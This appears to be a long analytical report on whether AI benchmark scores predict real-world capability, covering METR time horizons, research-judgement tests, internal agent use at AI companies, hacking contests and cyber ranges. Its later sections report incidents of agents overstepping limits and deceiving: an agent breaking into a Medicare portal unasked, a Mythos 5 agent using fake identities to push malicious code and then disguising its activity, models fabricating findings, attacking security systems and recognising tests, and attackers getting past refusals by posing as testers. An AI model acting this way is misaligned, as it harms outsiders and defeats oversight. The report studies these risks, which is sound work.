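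The recent growth also doesn't come from the easy part of the scale, the tasks that take humans between two and thirty minutes. Above thirty minutes, Fithian found that difficulty for AI rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

However, the 27-hour figure is for a verifiable task. The new collection also included judgement tasks of the kind that AI researchers face, and the models did much worse on these. In one, they scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR had already begun to use such tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included a test of conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026).

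Another judgement task in the collection was designing new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. But METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both statements can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful. A design might pass as a competent attempt and still not be worth running, perhaps because an existing test already measures the same thing. Many research proposals by people fail this way too. On that reading, the models could produce competent designs but not yet ones that METR wanted. The improvement over one year is real but hard to express as a rate, because nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

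### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers also have to recognise other people's good ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, in which models chose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 comparisons. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score from about 40% to 60%, so the best model may have had no skill at this. In November, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it.

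Differences of this size could easily be luck, so they do not show that models had become worse at judging research. But a model as good as the human estimate would almost never score near 50% on 92 pairs. The rerun is therefore good evidence that these models, at least as Wang tested them, had not matched the human estimate, although they were far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming.

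It is less clear how well the test measures judgement in general, because it covers one field and measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was any good, and that is possible only for proposals that somebody funded. Kahneman and Klein would not have expected human intuition to be very reliable under those conditions. A model could in principle disagree with the experts because it was right, although a score near chance looks more like guessing.

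### A lasting gap or a delay

Some think the gap between automatic scores and expert judgement might last, because developers train models on answers that a program can check, and questions of judgement rarely have such answers. Others think it might close as better elicitation and later models raise expert assessments to the current level of automatic scores.

A 24-point gap measured at one time could reflect either a delay or a lasting shortfall. If automatic scores and maintainers' approvals both rise by 20 points a year, the gap stays the same, but approvals reach any given level about 14 months after automatic scores do. The gap would be lasting in a sense that matters only if approvals rose more slowly than automatic scores or levelled off.

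In METR's March study, approvals seemed to rise more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 points a year. The evidence for this is thin, and METR itself treats it as no more than suggestive. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approvals rose faster than automatic scores.

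The reasons for rejection are more informative, and they suggest a delay. The later Anthropic models made less serious mistakes than the earlier ones, and bad formatting is easier to correct than a misunderstood problem. Projects could also write down most of what the maintainers wanted. An agent with a style guide and comments on its first attempt should do better than one with neither, and the agents in both METR studies had only a basic harness.

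Developers could also use expert judgement to train models. METR pointed out in 2025 that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if language models can judge messy work well enough to give useful feedback during training. This has become more plausible for code, because testers now treat a maintainer's decision as a target. The coding company Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in a comparison by Anthropic. The figure can't be compared with METR's, because the tasks are different, but it shows that the best models still fell well short by this standard. A model trained on such scores may learn to write code that scores well instead of code that is easy to maintain.

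The evidence for a lasting gap is stronger for research judgement. A model can't fix a poor choice between two proposals by reading a style guide, and it has no quick feedback from which to learn to choose better. The newer models failed on *TASTE*, as would be expected if this skill does not improve along with programming. But the better ratings for designing tests suggest that some research judgement does improve, and both results come from small numbers of tasks.

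Broader measures of progress don't settle whether AI improves faster at tasks that are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. But progress did not accelerate on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which sets models unusual machine-learning problems and scores their solutions automatically. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not focused their training on working without tools, as WeirdML requires. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, progress depends partly on where developers direct their training, and they could direct more of it at judgement tasks once they have a reasonable way to score them.

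For software, the gap is more likely to be a delay. For judging which research is worth doing, the evidence so far slightly favours a lasting gap, though it may last only a few years at the current pace. The same kind of experiment could distinguish a delay from a lasting gap. METR has suggested comparing how long AI agents and people take to reach a finished change when both can respond to a reviewer's comments. If the agents need one more round than people do, reviewers only have to spend a little more time, but if they are still making the same mistakes after five rounds, better feedback alone won't close the gap.

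## Observations of AI at work inside companies

AI companies already use agents in conditions similar to those of METR's proposed experiment, with people commenting on the work and asking for changes. The companies' records cover tasks that somebody wanted done. The request may be vague, and the person who made it may reconsider it halfway through and can step in when the agent goes wrong. Tests leave out most of this so that every model faces the same conditions.

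The records have no control group, so if researchers run more experiments after they start using agents, something else may be the reason. People also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which can hide progress. Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI and choose what to publish.

### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff used coding agents. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the humans worked.

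These figures measure how much OpenAI used its agents, not how much the agents helped. Researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025. The decline in requests for technical help is more persuasive evidence that the agents helped. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run help channel that took over the questions.

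OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the total. People set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence that each task had succeeded or failed, and excluded the uncertain cases. It grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a human would take. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting assisted work would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length.

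A follow-up in November gave the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. The 25% rate is a little surprising because a program can check whether such code works and how fast it is, but evidently that isn't enough to make a task easy for agents.

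### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used measurements from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared these with horizons for the companies' own tasks. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, which came from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

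Naam also estimated that the best models of 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" for tasks of up to a few days, far longer than 12 minutes, but the intern works under human direction.

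OpenAI's figures in the table allow a rough check. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two success rates for each month, gives these horizons for work without intervention:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. It is very imprecise, because both success rates in the table are far below 80%, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes. The 50% horizon is more reliable.

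Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal time horizon is growing far more slowly than forecasts predict. That is true at an 80% success rate, where the horizon hardly moved. At a 50% success rate, it doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tests.

The 80% horizon may be short partly because some requests are impossible or the researcher abandons them. If 15% of requests are like that, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's addendum lists impossible tasks among the critics' objections.

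The two kinds of horizon also measure different things:

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Self-contained and clearly specified | Whatever researchers asked for |
| Human time | Mostly measured, using people new to the task | Estimated |
| Success | Automatic scoring | An AI classifier's verdict |
| Human help | None available | Available, but assisted successes don't count |

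Differences in how human time is measured could explain much of the gap. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long experts would take, because it times newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, and a newcomer would take five times as long, then 12 minutes at OpenAI would be an hour on METR's scale, and the factor of 33 would fall to about 7.

Interventions probably widen the gap too. A researcher may step in because she has had a better idea, even though the agent would have finished the original task without her. But researchers can also avoid giving agents tasks that seem hopeless, which makes the agents' success rates look better.

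Some of the gap is probably real, even though the factors of 33 and 41 don't measure how wrong METR's chart is. Even at a 50% success rate, the best public models' 27-hour horizon on METR's tests is about twelve times OpenAI's internal one, although the models weren't necessarily the same. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Naam is right that a company can't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job it can hand over without supervision.

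### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that agents speed up research much more than one might expect if they can reliably do only a few minutes of work alone. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment for the work.

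METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

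METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. He also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which limits what the assessment shows about the new models' abilities. But if METR is right, AI considerably sped up the research that produced those models, which was real work and often not clearly specified.

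Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they include its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

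An earlier Anthropic report shows how much the choice of what to publish can matter. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but sounded much more definite. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

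Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Computing power also drives progress, so if better algorithms are to double the overall rate by themselves, Anthropic must find them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

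$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing}}.$$

With the same computing power, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour because new improvements get harder to find, but she calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speedup at about twelve times.

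The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median self-reported speedup was threefold, but the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. This gap can arise when people finish many more tasks but some of the extra ones aren't worth much. METR (2026) also judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because few people took part and such questions rarely get well-calibrated answers. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

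### Who writes the code and who leads the research

Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of the work are higher for code than for research. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's account of a securities filing. But Anthropic estimated in a post that month that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

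The share of code Claude writes is weak evidence of autonomy, because an engineer can leave all the typing to Claude and still decide what to build. The amount of code isn't a good measure of productivity either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks at Anthropic is more relevant to ill-structured work. It reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, which is good evidence that models are improving at more than contest-like problems. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures, which count only successes that needed no human help.

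### Ordinary firms and laboratories

Companies that make AI agents are among the workplaces best suited to using them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used the company's coding agent, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This suggests many firms haven't found a profitable use for AI. But McKinsey asked only whether there was an effect, so the share would have stayed the same even if the gains at those companies had tripled. Competition can also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, so AI could be useful without raising profits.

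If AI makes some stages of laboratory research easier, the bottleneck may move to later stages such as testing. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar shift in eight scientific software projects, where agents updated old programs and people spent more of their time verifying the results.

### How short tasks can add up to large gains

Agents can greatly speed up research even if they can't work unsupervised for long, provided people divide up the work and check it. Suppose a researcher splits an eight-hour job into 24 pieces of 20 minutes each, and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each piece right. If the agent does all 24 alone, and one uncaught mistake ruins the job, it succeeds about once in 200 tries.

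Suppose the researcher checks each piece and sends back the failures. The agent needs about 30 attempts in total. If each check takes three minutes, the researcher spends an hour and a half checking, plus the time it took to plan the pieces, on a job that would have taken eight hours. An agent with a 20-minute horizon at 80% success can therefore cut the researcher's time by up to a factor of five.

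The researcher in this example sets the problems and judges the answers, as a contest's organizers do, so a system that excels at contests could be extremely useful to her even if it couldn't do either of those things. This division of work could explain both the short horizons Naam found and the acceleration METR found, although the two findings come from different companies.

The time she saves depends heavily on how quickly she can check. If each check takes 15 minutes instead of three, she spends seven and a half hours checking and saves almost no time. Scientists in many fields may be in a similar position, since a model can suggest a hypothesis in seconds but the experiment to test it may take months.

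## Hacking contests and real intrusions

Hacking should suit AI systems trained on checkable problems, because much of it is quick to check. A stolen password, for example, either opens an account or doesn't. AI systems have now entered hacking contests, attacked simulated networks and broken into real computers, so we can compare their contest scores with what they did elsewhere.

### Contests, ranges and real networks

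In a capture-the-flag contest, entrants break into prepared systems or take apart files to find a hidden string, the "flag", which proves they solved the problem. The problems usually fall into categories. In cryptography, entrants attack flawed encryption. In forensics, they recover information from damaged or disguised files. In reverse engineering, they work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Web problems involve a website built for the contest.

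A cyber range is a simulated computer network where an attacker can safely attempt many steps in a row, moving from one machine to the next. The table compares hacking contests and cyber ranges with a real intrusion, using Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem and the other features that make contests easier. As before, the entries are judgements.

| Feature | Capture-the-flag problem | Cyber range | Real intrusion |
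|---|---|---|---|
| Clear test of success | Yes | Yes | Often for getting in, less often for whether the stolen data is worth having |
| Solution known to exist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relevant facts available at the start | Mostly | Partly: the attacker has to explore | No: even the owner may have forgotten some of the machines |
| Effects of actions predictable | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Retries cheap | Yes | Yes | Yes across many targets, no against one that is on the alert |
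| Somebody responds | No | Usually not | Often |
| Mistakes costly | No | No | Yes: the attacker may lose access or get caught |

Retries are the hardest feature to judge. A thief who tries every car door on a street can fail at nearly all of them and still steal something, but a thief who needs the papers in one particular car can't risk setting off its alarm. Contests are more like the first kind of theft.

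### People and agents in the same contest

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI agents the same 17 problems. They held a 24-hour contest on a university campus, with new problems that no entrant could have looked up. Ninety-five people took part, and 41 of them joined the study and could use an AI assistant. The researchers also ran each of three Claude models in four harnesses, and these 12 combinations worked without human help. Each combination got up to three attempts per problem, each with a spending limit.

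The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. But this was the best of 12 combinations, and the median one solved only three or four problems. Combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 49% of the problems on average, compared with 15% for those with the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

| Category | Problems | Average success of the 12 combinations | Solved by the best combination |
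|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| Forensics | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Other | 5 | 28% | 2 |
| Web | 2 | 21% | 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 17% | 2 |

Tang and colleagues found that agents did best on problems that needed little interaction with their environment. An agent can often solve a cryptography problem by reading a file, writing a program and running it. In a web problem, it has to keep a connection open, wait for the site to respond, and change its plan. If agents' weakness at interaction lasts, contest results overstate how dangerous they are, because a real intrusion consists almost entirely of such interaction.

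However, the best combination solved both web problems. Two of the other harnesses failed at them largely because their tools couldn't hold a live session with a website, a limitation a programmer could fix. Categories of two to five problems are too small to support firm conclusions. For example, about 11 of the 17 successes in the "other" category came from one logic problem, which only 44% of the human teams solved. On the category's remaining four problems, the agents succeeded about six times in 48.

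After the contest, the best harness's developers had the agent retry the five problems it had failed, this time with occasional hints. It solved two more, raising its score to 5,700, which would have been enough for first place. One of the two involved a program that needed a screen, which the agent's computer didn't have. Working alone, the agent had used up its budget trying to make the program run. A person told it to study the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked.

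However, human direction often held the AI back during the contest. Many participants pasted in a problem with an instruction like "solve this", and novices tended to leave out details the model needed. The best agents beat most of the human teams, even though people in the study could use the same models. An unskilled attacker might therefore get more from an agent that directs itself than from an assistant that waits for instructions.

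### DARPA's challenges and other contests

The American defence research agency DARPA has run two hacking contests for machines. In one, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, programs attacked and defended one another without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then entered the capture-the-flag contest for humans at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last. Ten years later, an agent could come second in a university contest, although the DEF CON contest is harder.

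DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested defence. Seven teams built systems to search widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted, and to repair them without human help. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Those 18 flaws are the most useful result for judging how the systems would perform outside contests, because no organizer had guaranteed there was anything to find. Attackers also look for unknown flaws, so the same skill could help them. But finding a flaw is only one part of an intrusion, and the systems didn't have to break into anyone's network or decide what to do once inside.

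Success in one hacking contest seems to carry over to others. Tang and colleagues note that their best harness had already been among the top performers at Neurogrid, a capture-the-flag contest for AI agents only. This is transfer between similar tasks, and the more important question is whether it extends to attacks with many steps.

### Results on multi-step ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, uses both kinds of test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

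AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

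Contest skill therefore carried over only partly, since a model that solved most expert contest tasks still failed to finish the range in most attempts. The range was hard because the model had to get through every step, and the individual steps were probably not the main difficulty. If each step had been as hard as an expert contest task, with a 73% chance of success and no second tries, the model would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. It finished more often than that, so the steps must have been easier than expert contest tasks, or the model must have recovered from many of its failures.

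Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long sequence. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten.

AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts its average at around 22 steps, about the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts each, a rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck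 in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

These results also depend on how much computing the model can use. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. AISI expects a larger budget would have raised the model's scores, and a criminal group or a government could pay for one.

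The gap between contests and ranges has mostly closed for small, undefended networks, and it closed quickly. How a model would perform on a defended network is much less clear. In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and planned to build ranges with active monitoring and a response to intruders. A model that has never had a reason to avoid alarms might set off many on a real network, or it might learn to avoid them as soon as they carry a penalty.

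### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

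People chose the targets and built the harness, mostly around ordinary, publicly available security tools. They got around Claude's training to refuse harmful work by claiming to be employees of security firms testing defences, and didn't switch off any safeguards. The deception worked until the sustained activity exposed them.

Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, which included exploring networks, finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. People also decided when Claude could use stolen passwords and which data to take.

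Claude could run unattended for hours, but people chose the goals, supplied the resources and made the most important decisions. The 80–90% figure doesn't show who was in charge, and neither does the share of code that Claude writes at Anthropic.

Claude also made false claims, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. An invented flag scores nothing in a capture-the-flag contest, but the spies had to spend time checking what Claude told them, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false password is easy to catch by trying it, but it is harder to tell whether a document is secret and important, and no contest requires entrants to do that.

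Anthropic is reporting misuse of its own product, so it has reasons both to play down the damage and to emphasise how capable Claude is. It could also see only the part of the operation that passed through Claude, so the people involved may have done more work elsewhere than the estimate allows for.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, though nobody had asked it to. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending as part of internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

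The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way in without a password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read some internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

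The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Anthropic had already reported that Claude got into government agencies' systems during the espionage campaign, but people had chosen those targets. In the Medicare case, the agent chose the target itself to reach a goal people had set.

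It is hard to tell how much skill the break-in took, because the portal had a real weakness that a contest entrant of modest skill might also have found. The case is more informative about what the agent is inclined to do, which hacking contests don't test. A human researcher who couldn't find a figure would normally email the department or leave a gap in the report. Nobody seems to have told the agent not to break in, but few people would think to say that to someone looking up statistics.

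Nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, and the agency's security staff found the email the next day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response.

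### Mythos 5 and a real software project

The following month, AISI ran 122 attempts at two cyber ranges with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organisations across ten of the attempts.

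In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently as an indirect way to solve the range. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the attempts within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

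Nine of the ten attempts used Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 made with that model. The tenth was one of 35 made with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, partly because the attempts weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

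In some attempts, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so it appeared impossible to complete without going beyond the range. That explains part of the behaviour, since an agent given an impossible task will probably try unusual approaches. But some agents also went beyond the range when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

At first, AISI couldn't tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. In October, AISI reported that it had replayed the scenario and that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. A simple misunderstanding is therefore a less likely explanation for the attacks.

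As AISI stresses, its settings don't reflect how the public uses these models, but some customers use them in fairly similar settings. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety filters it builds into the generally available Fable 5.

Similar incidents occurred that summer. Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* summarises OpenAI's disclosure that an agent had reached the open web during a test and hacked a prominent startup by itself. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own cyber evaluations.

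More capable models don't always behave worse. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, though they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. AISI found the opposite trend at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier models did. Hacking scores rose at both companies, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the scores.

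### What the scores anticipated

Contest scores gave a fairly good idea of the technical skill that agents later used in real intrusions. Tang and colleagues tested Claude models released around the time of the espionage campaign. In both the tests and the campaign, agents did most of the technical work alone, sometimes got stuck or went wrong, and benefited from small amounts of human direction.

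Range results would have understated the risk of real intrusions. No model finished "The Last Ones" until April 2026, about seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign. Someone relying on that range in September 2025 would have concluded that AI couldn't yet carry out a whole intrusion, which was true of an AI working alone against a single network. But the spies had people to make the decisions Claude couldn't, and their campaign could succeed even if they failed at most of their targets. If an attacker has a 10% chance against each of 30 independent targets, the chance of getting into at least one is about 96%.

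The scores revealed much less about how agents would deal with people. A capture-the-flag problem has no maintainer to deceive, so a model's score doesn't measure how persuasively it would lie. Mythos 5 failed to persuade the maintainer, but one failure is little evidence about how it would do with a hundred maintainers, some of them tired or in a hurry.

Contests also leave out detection, which limited the damage in two of the three cases. Anthropic noticed the spies' activity on its own service, and AISI noticed its agent's traffic. In the Medicare case, detection came too late to stop anything. The maintainer is the only target known to have stopped an attack, so these cases provide little evidence about how agents would do against a company with a good security team.

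The three cases are also a biased sample, because the public learns only about intrusions that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. All three became known partly because an AI developer or a government tester could review records of what the model had done. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves no such records with a developer, so a successful intrusion of that kind might be mistaken for a person's work or never become known.

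## Inferring dangerous autonomy from contest results

Before releasing a model, developers have to judge how much harm it could do, rather than wait to find out from a successful intrusion. They judge mostly from tests, and a contest win is one more piece of evidence.

### The parts of dangerous autonomy

To do serious harm without human help, an AI system would need the technical skill for each step and the ability to run unattended, recover from errors and obtain resources. It would also need the propensity and the opportunity to do such harm. Opportunity depends on what people allow the system to do, what tools and connections they give it, and where they use it.

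Contests measure some of these parts much better than others. A person who wants to cause the harm may be able to supply what the system lacks.

| Part | Do contests measure it? | Could a human attacker supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical steps | Yes | Partly, if the attacker is skilled |
| Long unattended operation | Partly: for hours or days, not months | Yes, by checking in now and then |
| Recovery from errors | Partly: the entrant usually learns quickly that it has failed | Partly |
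| Obtaining resources | No: the developer provides them | Yes |
| Propensity | Hardly at all | Yes, if the system complies |
| Opportunity | No: the organisers have given permission | Yes |

A contest win is better evidence of what a criminal could do with an AI system than of what the system might do on its own.

Researchers have other tests for what contests miss, but these have problems too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that might let an AI slip out of human control, such as deception and self-preservation. It found no study whose results were very likely to hold outside the experiment. It called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence was limited, not that the risk was small. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so they can't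 rule out much about today's models. For the most dangerous traits, a realistic test may also be too risky to run.

Propensity is especially hard to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that deliberately gave an agent the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, chose to attack in 56% of runs, and the newer Astra never did. Yet AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right because the tests were different, but neither shows how often Astra would attack in general.

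Girit, Hariharan and Shor report in METR's *Notes* (2026) that recent models can also increasingly distinguish tests of behaviour from tests of ability, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait.

### How far a win should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an estimate given new evidence. Under this rule, a result should raise the estimated probability that a claim is true only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The estimate should rise more when this difference is larger. Here the claim is that a system is dangerous, meaning that it could do serious harm on its own.

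Suppose that 20 of 100 new AI systems are dangerous and the other 80 are harmless, but nobody knows which are which. Each enters a hacking contest against people. The dangerous systems win 95% of the time, and the harmless ones win 60% of the time because the contest tests only part of what makes a system dangerous. If the testers use a poor harness or too little computing power, the win rates fall to 50% for the dangerous systems and 30% for the harmless ones.

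| Result | Dangerous systems | Harmless systems | Chance that a system with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, good elicitation | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| Loss, good elicitation | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| Win, weak elicitation | 10 | 24 | 29% |
| Loss, weak elicitation | 10 | 56 | 15% |

With good elicitation, a win raises the estimated probability that a system is dangerous only from 20% to about 28%, because most winners are harmless. A loss is much more informative. It lowers the probability to about 3%, because a dangerous system would hardly ever lose.

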